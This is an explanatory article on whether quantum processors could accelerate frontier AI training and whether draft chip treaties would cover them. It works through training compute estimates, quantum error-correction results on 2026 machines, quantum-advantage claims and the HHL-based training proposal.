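# Could quantum processors speed up the training of frontier AI, and would chip treaties cover them?

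## What does training a frontier model take, and what does a quantum computer do differently?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's larger Claude models. Developers train these systems on big clusters of classical chips, the ordinary digital processors that work on bits. A quantum processor instead manipulates qubits, hardware elements whose state follows quantum mechanics. For some problems, researchers know quantum methods that need far fewer steps than any known classical method. Several proposals for limiting AI development would count and track classical chips. If quantum processors could take over part of the training, they might both speed it up and fall outside these rules, which are still drafts because no treaty on AI chips is in force.

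### Training as repeated gradient descent

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters. The formula takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random. The computer runs a batch of text through the formula, compares the predictions with the tokens that really came next, and boils the mismatch down to a single number, the loss. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which is a list of how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The computer shifts every weight a little in the opposite direction and goes on to the next batch. In symbols:

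w ← w − ηg

Here w is the weights, g is the gradient and η is a small step size. This rule is called gradient descent. Developers use refined versions of it, but they repeat the same loop over a great deal of text. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* puts the training data for the largest models at tens of trillions of tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3 in 2020.

This loop on raw text is only the first stage, pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a model acquires much of its skill at science problems and code in the reinforcement learning that follows. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and further gradient steps make high-scoring attempts more likely.

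Nearly all the arithmetic in both stages is matrix multiplication. A layer of the network holds its weights in a table of, say, 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and multiplies that table by a list of 10,000 numbers representing a token. That takes 100 million multiplications, all independent of one another. Graphics processors (GPUs) suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Developers also spread the work across many chips by giving each one a share of the batch or a slice of a table too big for one chip's memory. The gradient steps still have to run in order, because each one starts from the weights the previous one produced.

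### Counting the operations

People usually measure a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that the chip stores in a kind of scientific notation. A rule of thumb gives the total from two figures.

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for analysing how models scale, explains where the 6 comes from. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to get the gradient takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP, because the chip has to find how the loss depends on both the weights and the inputs of each layer. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls the formula the standard approximation and adds that only the active parameters count in mixture-of-experts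 models, where each token passes through only some of the weights.

By the rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that draft treaties use as their unit of computing capacity, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on such work, roughly 40% of its peak. One H100 would need about 475 years. Ten thousand H100s together deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish in 1.5 million seconds, a little over 17 days. With batches of 10 million tokens, the training takes a million gradient steps of 1.5 seconds each.

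The 70-billion-parameter version of an openly released language model is about this size. *Apertus* (2025) puts its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by adding up the network's major operations individually instead of using the rule of thumb.

The same total can also be calculated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that peak actually achieved. The European Union's AI Act recognises both methods, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, applies both to the training of those models. The large model took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the 10²⁵ at which the Act's stricter tier begins. The worked example would also fall below that threshold. The hardware method needs no information about the model, which makes it convenient for an outside inspector.

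Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is some 83 times the worked example, and 100,000 chips running at the same sustained speed would need about 145 days to complete it. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Working out the FLOP for that run would also require knowing how long it lasted.

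The newest figure from a developer is lower than many outsiders expected. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). No outside party has audited the claim, but it still seems better evidence than outside guesses, and at least one outsider has revised his estimate. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the same thread, cut his estimate of the training compute for one line of Claude models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. About 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore a reasonable estimate for a frontier run in late 2026, with an error of perhaps a factor of five either way.

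### Qubits, interference and measurement

A qubit has two basic states, 0 and 1, and can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. The weights are called *amplitudes*, and the chance of each result is the square of its amplitude's size. Amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so they can cancel, and quantum computing depends on this. *Quantum and AI*, an introduction from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), likens superposition to a spinning coin, "both heads and tails at once until it lands". The analogy leaves out cancellation, because a coin's probabilities are never negative and can only add up.

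A standard operation called the Hadamard gate shows the difference. It turns the state 0 into an equal superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and the state 1 into one with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. Applying it once to a qubit in state 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, like a coin toss. Applying it twice before measuring always gives 0, whereas a coin is as random after two tosses as after one. Two routes lead to the result 1, one through 0 with amplitude ½ and one through 1 with amplitude −½, and they cancel. The two routes to the result 0 each have amplitude ½, and they add up to an amplitude of 1, which makes that result certain. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and designing a quantum algorithm largely means arranging for wrong answers to cancel.

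The number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit. Two qubits have four basic states (00, 01, 10, 11), each with its own amplitude, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Thirty-seven qubits have about 137 billion amplitudes, more than the number of weights in the worked example. Qubits are entangled when their joint state can't be described by listing a separate state for each qubit.

A quantum computer can put its input register into a superposition of every possible input and compute a function on all of them in one pass, but measuring at that point gives only one random input and its function value. A classical computer could get the same result by picking an input at random. Any quantum advantage has to come from interference after the computation and before the measurement, which requires a problem with structure that an algorithm can exploit. For many problems, nobody has found such structure.

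Measurement also limits how much information a quantum computer can output. Measuring n qubits yields n bits and destroys the superposition, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state beforehand for another try. In 1973 the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved that n qubits, on their own, cannot deliver more than n bits of classical information, however many amplitudes describe them. If a quantum computer had produced the example's 100 billion trained weights as the amplitudes of 37 qubits, the weights would total 1.6 trillion bits at 16 bits each, but each run would yield only 37 bits. Even in the ideal case, extracting them would take over 40 billion runs, with the state rebuilt from scratch each time. Realistic readout, the recovery of ordinary numbers from a quantum state by repeated measurement, takes more runs because the results are random samples. Estimating a single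 probability near one half to within 0.001 takes about 250,000 samples. Quantum computers therefore work best on problems with short answers, such as the factors of a number, whereas a training run produces an enormous list of numbers.

### Errors, logical qubits and T gates

A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, such as an ion, an atom or a superconducting circuit. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control disturb it. The OECD puts current error rates at 0.1% to 1%, while most commercial uses would need 0.0001%. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of failing, a computation of 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of running without a fault, and one of 10,000 operations has about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

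Quantum error correction finds errors by measuring only whether qubits agree. It cannot directly use the classical method of keeping copies and taking a majority vote, because qubits cannot be copied and measuring their values destroys the superposition. In the simplest scheme, three entangled physical qubits represent one, and the amplitudes of 0 and 1 become the amplitudes of 000 and 111. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits match, and whether the second and third do. If the first pair disagrees and the second pair agrees, the first qubit has flipped, and the machine flips it back. The checks reveal nothing about the two amplitudes, so the superposition survives.

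This three-qubit scheme detects flips between 0 and 1 but not errors that reverse an amplitude's sign. Practical codes protect against both and use many more physical qubits. Each encoded qubit is called a logical qubit, and a computer is called fault-tolerant if its error correction keeps long computations reliable.

The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on how good the hardware is. In the surface code, the most studied scheme, a logical qubit of size d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. The code only helps if the physical error rate is below about 1%; above that, adding qubits makes logical errors more frequent. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, a common rule of thumb is that the logical error rate falls tenfold each time d rises by two. A logical qubit of size 11 uses 241 physical qubits and would fail about once in ten million rounds of checking, while one of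 size 25 uses 1,249 and would fail about once in a hundred trillion. Classical electronics have to read the checks and work out the corrections throughout the computation, which is one reason a quantum processor never runs without them.

Error correction also makes some of a quantum computer's basic operations, called gates, take much more work than others. The surface code handles one group, the Clifford gates, fairly easily. But a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that uses only Clifford gates and starts from ordinary 0s and 1s, so these gates alone offer no useful speedup. The usual addition is the T gate, which rotates the amplitude of state 1 by 45 degrees in the complex plane. Clifford and T gates together are enough for any quantum computation. The usual way to perform a T gate reliably is to prepare many noisy helper states, distil a few clean ones from them,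 and use up one clean state per gate. Because this is most of the work, researchers estimate a quantum algorithm's running time by counting its T gates.

Given that count, a quantum processor is a poor substitute for a GPU. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes a quantum processor on the order of a thousand T gates, whereas an H100 performs hundreds of trillions of floating-point operations per second. Running today's training procedure operation by operation on quantum hardware would be far too slow, so the case for quantum training depends entirely on algorithms that need far fewer steps.

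### Quadratic and exponential speedups

The kind of speedup determines how many fewer steps a quantum computer needs as a problem grows. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum step count grows as the square root of the classical one. The standard example is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one marked item among N unsorted ones in about √N look-ups, where a classical search needs on the order of N. With an exponential speedup, the quantum step count grows only as the logarithm of the classical one. Exponential speedups are rare and require problems with very particular structure. Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers comes close to an exponential speedup over the best known classical method.

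| Classical steps | Steps with a quadratic speedup | Steps with an exponential speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | about 20 |
| 10¹² | 10⁶ | about 40 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁹ | about 60 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | about 2.4 × 10¹² | about 82 |

The last row uses the FLOP total from the worked example only to illustrate scale; it does not imply that anyone has an algorithm that speeds up a whole training run this way. Even a quadratic speedup would probably reduce the total by less than the row shows, because gradient steps have to run in order. If the speedup applied within each of the million steps, each step would shrink from 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to about 2.4 × 10⁹, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵, a thousand times the figure in the table. A fault-tolerant quantum step also takes much longer than a classical one, so a quantum method with fewer steps is faster only on problems large enough for the saved steps to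 outweigh the slower speed of each step. The crossover point is the problem size and running time at which the two methods take equally long.

### Why governments look to chips

Chips are a more practical means of limiting or monitoring AI development than data, algorithms or trained models, because they are physical objects and the others are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the properties that make chips useful for this: large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips drawing a lot of power in one place; an owner or a government can deny access to hardware; computing power is measurable; and a small number of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion,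 or some $50,000 per H100-equivalent with the buildings included. Five companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips can also be counted across borders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Governments already restrict exports of such hardware, and the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would go further by capping training FLOP and tracking AI chips. Better algorithms weaken this approach because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. McCandlish made that point about Anthropic's own models, as IT之家 reported, and said that the company now favours a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. At the speed in the worked example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP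 occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP occupies about 3,200 for the same period, which is still a sizeable installation but much easier to hide.

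## How good are quantum computers at the end of 2026?

Three kinds of hardware lead the field. Trapped-ion computers hold ions (charged atoms) in electric fields and operate on them with lasers. Superconducting computers use circuits on a chip, cooled to near absolute zero. Neutral-atom computers hold uncharged atoms in focused laser beams. Ions and atoms can move, so any two qubits can meet and interact, but moving them takes time. Superconducting qubits stay in place and interact only with their neighbours, but they interact thousands of times faster.

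Quantum computers are still small, but the best of them can now store a logical qubit with very few errors, which none could do two years ago. Computing with logical qubits has improved more slowly.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Logical qubits | Error per operation | Longest logical computation | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum Helios (trapped ions) | 98 | 1 at size 7, 2 at size 5, up to 8 at size 3 | Physical: 8 in 10,000. Logical, size 5: 7 in 100,000 | 209 two-qubit Clifford operations in a row; 40 operations when T gates are included | About 5 logical operations a second |
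| Google Willow (superconducting) | 105 | 1 at size 7, 2 at size 3 | Storage only: 77 in 100,000 per correction cycle | One transfer of a state between two logical qubits | About 900,000 correction cycles a second |
| IBM Boston (superconducting) | 156 | 70, with error detection only | Physical: 1 to 2 in 1,000. After discarding bad runs: 18 in 100,000 | 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates | About 6,000 gates a second, counting only the runs kept |
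| Harvard system (neutral atoms) | 448 | Dozens at small sizes | Physical: about 5 in 1,000 | Circuits with hundreds of state transfers | Milliseconds per correction cycle |

The counts in the logical qubits column are not directly comparable, so a machine with 70 is not necessarily 70 times better than a machine with 1. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) points out that researchers use "logical qubit" broadly for today's prototypes. It proposes asking which operations a logical qubit supports, whether its error rate is below that of the physical qubits, and whether adding physical qubits lowers its error rate further.

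### Helios and the five errors per million

The lowest error rate so far comes from Helios, a trapped-ion computer that the company Quantinuum sells access to. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) put a logical qubit into a known state, ran 20 correction cycles (full rounds of the checks that look for errors) and measured it. They counted a failure if the measured value, after correction, differed from the one they had put in. They did this at three code sizes (physicists say "distances"), using the color code, a relative of the surface code.

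| Code size | Qubits holding data | All qubits used | Runs | Failures | Errors per million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

The headline figure of five errors per million cycles is therefore based on three failures in 29,000 runs, each counted as 20.5 cycles (the extra half covers preparing the state). With so few failures, the 95% range is about 2 to about 15 per million. The rate is an average over many runs of 20 cycles, and nobody kept a qubit alive for a million cycles.

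The trend across the three sizes is stronger evidence than the last row alone. A fit to all three results shows the error rate falling by a factor of about 12, give or take two or three, each time the size rises by two. In the standard theory, that factor is the threshold (the physical error rate at which correction stops helping) divided by the machine's physical error rate, so Helios is operating at roughly a twelfth of the threshold. If the trend continued, a logical qubit of size 11 would use 181 physical qubits and fail about 3 times in 100 million cycles. No one has tested that on a machine, and new kinds of error sometimes appear only when the familiar ones become rare.

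Quantinuum (2026) gives a figure of "up to 37" physical qubits per logical qubit, but this counts only the ions that hold data. Another 36 ions carry out the error checks, so one logical qubit of size 7 takes up three quarters of Helios.

Much of the improvement came from dealing with ions that stray from the two energy levels Helios uses as 0 and 1. A barium ion has eight closely spaced levels, and an ion that slips into one of the other six stops behaving as a qubit and spreads errors to the ions it interacts with. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to push these ions back, which cut the number of stray ions 6.5-fold. They also alternated the ions between holding data and checking for errors, so that the machine could regularly reset most of them. Adding the laser pulses to this alternation reduced logical errors fourfold at size 3 and eightfold at size 5.

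The team worked out the corrections after the experiment ended, using a program that is generally too slow to keep up with the machine. They also tried faster programs, including two neural networks running on an Nvidia H100, which could keep up. With the neural networks, the improvement per step was seven- or eightfold instead of twelvefold.

### Storing a qubit and computing with it

These results all measure memory, meaning how well the machine keeps a logical qubit in its starting state. In a computation, logical qubits also have to interact, which adds operations that can fail and lets errors spread from one qubit to another.

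Lavasani and colleagues also measured the error per operation on a pair of logical qubits. They applied up to 209 random two-qubit Clifford operations, followed by one that should undo all the others, and checked whether the qubits had returned to their starting state. At size 5 the error was about 7 in 100,000 per operation, give or take 3. That is 14 times the headline rate but well below the 95 in 100,000 for the same test on bare physical qubits. They could not run the test at size 7 because a pair of qubits that size would need 146 ions, too many for Helios.

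A month earlier, in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) had reported a higher error rate on the same machine, 28 in 100,000 per two-qubit logical operation. Their code, Helix, is more compact and packs two logical qubits into 20 data qubits. Neither team discarded any runs to reach these figures, so both results reflect actual error correction.

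At 7 errors per 100,000 operations, a sequence of 10,000 has about an even chance of finishing without an error. But this rate covers only Clifford operations. T gates are harder, partly because the machine has to work out its corrections during the computation. Lavasani and colleagues name this as the next step. In the legal warnings in its announcement, Quantinuum tells investors that the results may not carry over to logical computation.

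Helios has run protected T gates on a small scale. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) encoded up to eight logical qubits at size 3 and included T gates. The largest circuit that passed their test had 40 operations on four logical qubits and needed about ten T gates on average.

### Google's Willow on the same measure

Google's Willow chip was the first to show clearly that a larger surface code makes fewer errors. In its original paper, published in *Nature* in December 2024, Google reported 1,430 errors per million cycles at size 7, and the rate roughly halved with each step up in size. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives a later rate of 772 per million for Willow in comparable tests, about 150 times the Helios figure. The two logical qubits use similar numbers of physical qubits, with 97 for the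 size-7 surface code and 73 for the color code.

How much errors fall at each step matters more than the present gap. If they only halve, a machine needs many more steps, and so many more qubits, to reach a given reliability. Quantinuum estimates, according to Live Science, that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits on a future trapped-ion machine and about 900,000 on a superconducting one. The company is comparing itself with a competitor, and its estimate assumes that the trend holds far beyond size 7. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who took no part in the experiment but has written papers with Quantinuum staff, estimated more loosely that a useful machine would need less than a million physical qubits.

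Willow is much faster than Helios. Its correction cycle takes about a millionth of a second, while Helios's takes several thousandths of a second because it has to move ions around and cool them. A million cycles would take about a second on Willow and an hour or more on Helios.

Google has done little computation with logical qubits on Willow so far. In a separate color-code experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, its researchers transferred a state from one size-3 logical qubit to another with a fidelity (closeness to the intended state) of 87% to 91%. On IBM's superconducting hardware, *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports 2,200 to 2,400 errors per million rounds. The patches of qubits were rectangular, with size 6 against one kind of error and only size 3 against the other.

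### The Harvard atoms

The largest of these systems by qubit count is at Harvard, where Dolev Bluvstein, Mikhail Lukin and colleagues used up to 448 neutral atoms. Their paper, which *Nature* published online in November 2025, covers more of what a full computer needs than any single Helios experiment. In a circuit with four rounds of correction, errors fell 2.14-fold from one surface-code size to the next. The team also performed logical operations beyond the Clifford group. They reused atoms in the middle of a computation, which allowed circuits with dozens of logical qubits and hundreds of state transfers.

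Each of Harvard's logical qubits is much less reliable than the one on Helios. Physical two-qubit gates on the Harvard atoms fail about 5 times in 1,000, and atoms sometimes escape from their traps. Cycles take milliseconds, as they do with ions.

In 2025 QuEra, a company that grew out of the Harvard group and its collaborators at MIT, published a demonstration of distillation for T gates. The demonstration used logical qubits to turn five noisy helper states into one better one. A long computation would need millions or billions of these better states.

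### What IBM and the University of Chicago did

In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced a logical computation far larger than any of these. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a circuit on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. They collected 2,051 results, each a string of 70 bits, in 16.1 minutes. The circuit is random, so the strings have no use in themselves, and the task is only to draw them with the right probabilities.

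The machine detected errors but did not correct them, although IBM (2026) called the technique "a new error correction method" in its announcement. The researchers threw away every run in which a check failed. They used 97 physical qubits, 70 for the computation and 27 for the checks. So few checks can often reveal an error but not its location, which is needed to correct it. About 6 runs in 10,000 passed, so the 2,051 results took around 3.5 million runs.

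Some faults got past the checks. The researchers estimated, with 95% confidence, that the fidelity of the accepted runs was at least 0.284. They could not measure it directly on the full circuit, so they removed the T gates, leaving a Clifford circuit that a classical computer can simulate, and measured a fidelity of 0.32 on that. They then added the T gates only where the checks would not react to them, and calculated that this could lower the fidelity by no more than about 0.013. The reasoning is careful and assumes less about the hardware than earlier methods did, but it still assumes that the T gates add no errors of their own.

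That is a fair assumption on this hardware, but it also means that the 468 T gates are not the resource-intensive kind. IBM's machine carries out a T gate by shifting the timing of later control pulses, which takes almost no resources and involves no distillation. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how soon a machine could run 468 protected T gates.

Discarding runs also stops working as circuits grow. Doubling the size of a circuit, with the same error rates, would square the share of runs that pass, to about 1 in 3 million. Collecting 2,000 results would then take around 19 days instead of 16 minutes. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that detection alone cannot scale indefinitely. Error correction avoids the problem because it repairs errors so that the run can continue.

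### Did it beat classical computers?

"Quantum advantage" means that a quantum computer has done something that classical computers cannot do in a practical amount of time. Martiel and colleagues support their claim with a proof and a set of estimates. The proof concerns circuits of this type as they grow, and it depends on two unproven conjectures that most specialists find plausible. It cannot show that classical computers are unable to simulate this particular 70-qubit circuit. For that, the researchers examined the leading simulation methods and judged all of them infeasible, though they acknowledged that better methods might appear. IBM's research director, Jay Gambetta, was less guarded, saying, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

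Within weeks, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) presented a better method. It uses the fact that the 70 qubits formed an open chain, each interacting only with its neighbours. The simulation moves along the chain from one end to the other, whereas most simulations follow the circuit forward in time and have to track all 70 qubits at once. The largest table of numbers it needed had 2³⁵ entries, which fits in the memory of eight GPUs, and the number of T gates did not affect the amount of computation. On 256 H100s, it calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published results in 37.3 minutes.

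Calculating the probability of a known result is easier than producing new results. Manabe and colleagues project that the full task would take 10.6 minutes on the same 256 chips, which is less than the quantum computer took. The July circuit was therefore not beyond classical computers. Their calculation does agree with IBM's fidelity estimate, so the experiment did what IBM said it did.

IBM and the Chicago group then changed the circuit to a closed ring of 64 logical qubits, which removes the convenient ends of the chain. Manabe and colleagues judged the new circuit infeasible for their method. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) describes a November 24 preprint that reports sampling the ring circuit on eight GPUs in about the time the quantum machine needed. If that is right, the advantage was again short-lived. The two timings include different steps,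 so it isn't clear which was faster. But eight GPUs fit in a single server, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

In 2023 the Harvard group and QuEra ran a sampling circuit on 48 logical qubits, also discarding runs with detected errors, and a team that included IBM researchers soon found a fast classical simulation. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer claim, based on random circuits run on 61 qubits of IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk processor. These circuits lack the structure that IBM and Chicago used to check for errors. Removing it eliminates one feature that a classical simulation might exploit, but also means that errors can't be caught with those checks.

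Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, points out that noise makes it doubtful that the sampling experiments done so far can be scaled up, and that their results are hard to verify. He proposes repeating them on about 100 fault-tolerant logical qubits, which no machine yet has. An advantage there would be real, but the task would still be sampling, so we would learn very little from it about training a neural network.

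### Small, error-prone and fragile?

Proctor and colleagues provide the best comparison of size because they ran the same test on several machines. They used random circuits of single-qubit rotations and two-qubit gates to find the largest circuit that preserved at least 61% of the ideal signal. With bare physical qubits, that circuit had 1,504 operations on Helios, 216 on Willow and 204 on IBM Boston. Willow and IBM Boston are at a disadvantage because qubits that are not neighbours have to pass information through a chain of others.

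Today's quantum computers are still small, falling about five orders of magnitude short of what two well-studied useful problems require. Breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key takes about 1,400 logical qubits and 250 million operations. Finding an energy level of FeMoco, a molecule involved in nitrogen fixation, takes slightly more of both. A few hundred more physical qubits will not close the gap.

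How error-prone a quantum computer is now depends on the task. A stored logical qubit on Helios is about 150 times more reliable than a physical two-qubit gate on the same machine. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) gives an error of 8 in 10,000 for the physical gate. For general computation, full protection currently reduces how many operations Helios can handle. It managed 1,504 on bare qubits but only 40 on logical ones, because protected rotations and T gates need so many extra steps. Proctor and colleagues chose a simple code for that test, and a better one would do better.

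Quantum information is less fragile than it was, because error correction can preserve it through faults that would once have destroyed it. The hardware is still inconsistent. On the IBM processor in *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, the chance of losing a stored bit within five rounds of error correction ranged from 3.4% to 17.2%, depending on which patch of the chip held it.

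### Speed compared with one GPU

The same benchmark measures speed, accounting for the extra runs needed because of errors. With physical qubits, Willow performed 20 million operations a second, IBM Boston 310,000 and Helios 303. With logical qubits, Helios performed 4.9 a second.

An H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training. That is 20 million times Willow's rate on unprotected qubits and about 80 trillion times Helios's rate on logical qubits.

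The comparison overstates the quantum machines' performance, because one quantum operation does much less arithmetic than one FLOP. The logical circuits on Helios contained about one T gate for every four operations, so the machine ran roughly one T gate a second. A 16-bit multiplication takes about a thousand T gates, so Helios would need about a quarter of an hour to do one, which is longer than it can run without an error.

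Helios is slow even for a quantum computer, and later machines will be faster. Estimates for future superconducting computers commonly assume about ten microseconds per protected operation, or 100,000 operations a second. An H100 would still be four billion times faster. A quantum computer running at that speed would match one GPU only if each step of its training algorithm replaced at least four billion steps of the classical one.

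## Is there a quantum algorithm that trains a neural network faster?

On paper, there is a quantum algorithm that trains a neural network faster. The most complete proposal covers a series of gradient descent steps and is based on an older quantum algorithm for solving linear equations. It offers an exponential speedup in the number of weights, but only if the training meets several mathematical conditions. The way developers train large language models today does not meet them.

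### The algorithm for linear equations

A system of linear equations has the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix (a table of numbers), b is a known list of numbers and x is the list to be found. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) showed how a quantum computer can solve some of these systems in exponentially fewer steps than classical methods. Researchers call the algorithm HHL, after its inventors' initials.

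HHL needs a procedure that prepares b as the amplitudes of a quantum state, a procedure that gives the nonzero entries in any row of A, and a limit on A's condition number, κ. A symmetric matrix has directions, called eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a list. The stretching factors are its eigenvalues, and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring sign. Solving for x means splitting b into components along the eigenvectors and dividing each component by its eigenvalue.

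HHL does this to the amplitudes. It first writes each eigenvalue into a second register, next to the component it belongs to. It then rotates a helper qubit so that the amplitude of the helper's state 1 is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. Finally, it erases the second register and measures the helper. If the result is 1, the remaining state has the entries of x as its amplitudes, scaled so that the vector has length one; otherwise, the attempt has failed. With a technique related to Grover's search, about κ repetitions are enough.

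For N equations with at most s nonzero entries in each row, and an error of ε in the final state, the number of steps grows as:

log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

The conjugate gradient method, a standard classical choice, takes about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) steps. Suppose there are 10¹² equations with ten nonzero entries each, and an error of 0.01 is acceptable. With a condition number of 100, the formulas give about 4 × 10⁹ steps for HHL and 5 × 10¹⁴ for the classical method, ignoring constant factors. With a condition number of a million, HHL takes more steps than the classical method, about 4 × 10¹⁷ compared with 5 × 10¹⁶. *Quantum Linear System Solvers* (2024), a survey, describes later algorithms whose step counts depend less heavily on sparsity, precision and the condition number. For the best of these, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ instead of κ².

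The exponential speedup is probably real for some matrices. Harrow and colleagues proved that solving linear equations can reproduce any quantum computation. A classical method that was just as fast on every matrix would therefore let ordinary computers simulate quantum ones efficiently, which most specialists think is impossible.

In 2015 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed four conditions an application must meet to keep the speedup. The machine must load b quickly and apply A efficiently as a quantum operation, which usually means A is sparse (mostly zeros). The condition number must stay small as the system grows. Finally, a few facts about x must be enough for the user, because reading all N entries takes at least N runs.

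### Turning training into linear equations

Gradient descent is not linear, since the gradient usually depends on the weights in a complicated way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, proposed a way around this, which *Nature Communications* published in 2024. They write each training step as a polynomial:

change in u = F₀ + F₁u + F₂u² + …

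Here u is the list of weights, measured from a reference point, and u² stands for all the products of two weights. F₀ is −η times the gradient at the reference point, where η is the step size. F₁ is −η times the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. The later terms come from higher derivatives.

The next step is Carleman linearization, which treats each power of u as an unknown in its own right. A case with one weight shows how it works. Let the loss be ½u² + ⅓u³ and the step size 0.1. The gradient is u + u², so the update is:

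u(t+1) = 0.9u(t) − 0.1u(t)²

Now write y₁ for u and y₂ for u². The update becomes linear:

y₁(t+1) = 0.9y₁(t) − 0.1y₂(t)

But y₂ needs an update rule too, and squaring the original one gives:

u(t+1)² = 0.81u(t)² − 0.18u(t)³ + 0.01u(t)⁴

Higher powers have appeared. Giving them their own unknowns would bring in still higher ones, without end, so the method has to stop somewhere. Stopping at second order means dropping the last two terms, which leaves:

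y₂(t+1) = 0.81y₂(t)

(A continuous-time version would have 0.8 here. The extra 0.01 comes from moving in finite steps, and Liu and colleagues assume a step size small enough to neglect such corrections.)

The method then stacks the equations for all the time steps into one system. With a starting weight of 0.5 and two training steps, there are six unknowns and six equations:

y₁(0) = 0.5 and y₂(0) = 0.25

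y₁(1) − 0.9y₁(0) + 0.1y₂(0) = 0 and y₂(1) − 0.81y₂(0) = 0

y₁(2) − 0.9y₁(1) + 0.1y₂(1) = 0 and y₂(2) − 0.81y₂(1) = 0

Solving them gives y₁(2) = 0.3623, whereas real gradient descent reaches 0.3644. The small difference is the price of dropping the higher powers.

With d weights, T training steps and powers up to order K, the number of unknowns is (T+1)(d + d² + … + dᴷ). For 100 billion weights, a million steps and powers up to order three, that is about 10³⁹. No classical computer could store that many values, but 130 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent them. An algorithm related to HHL solves the system, and repeated measurement recovers the final weights.

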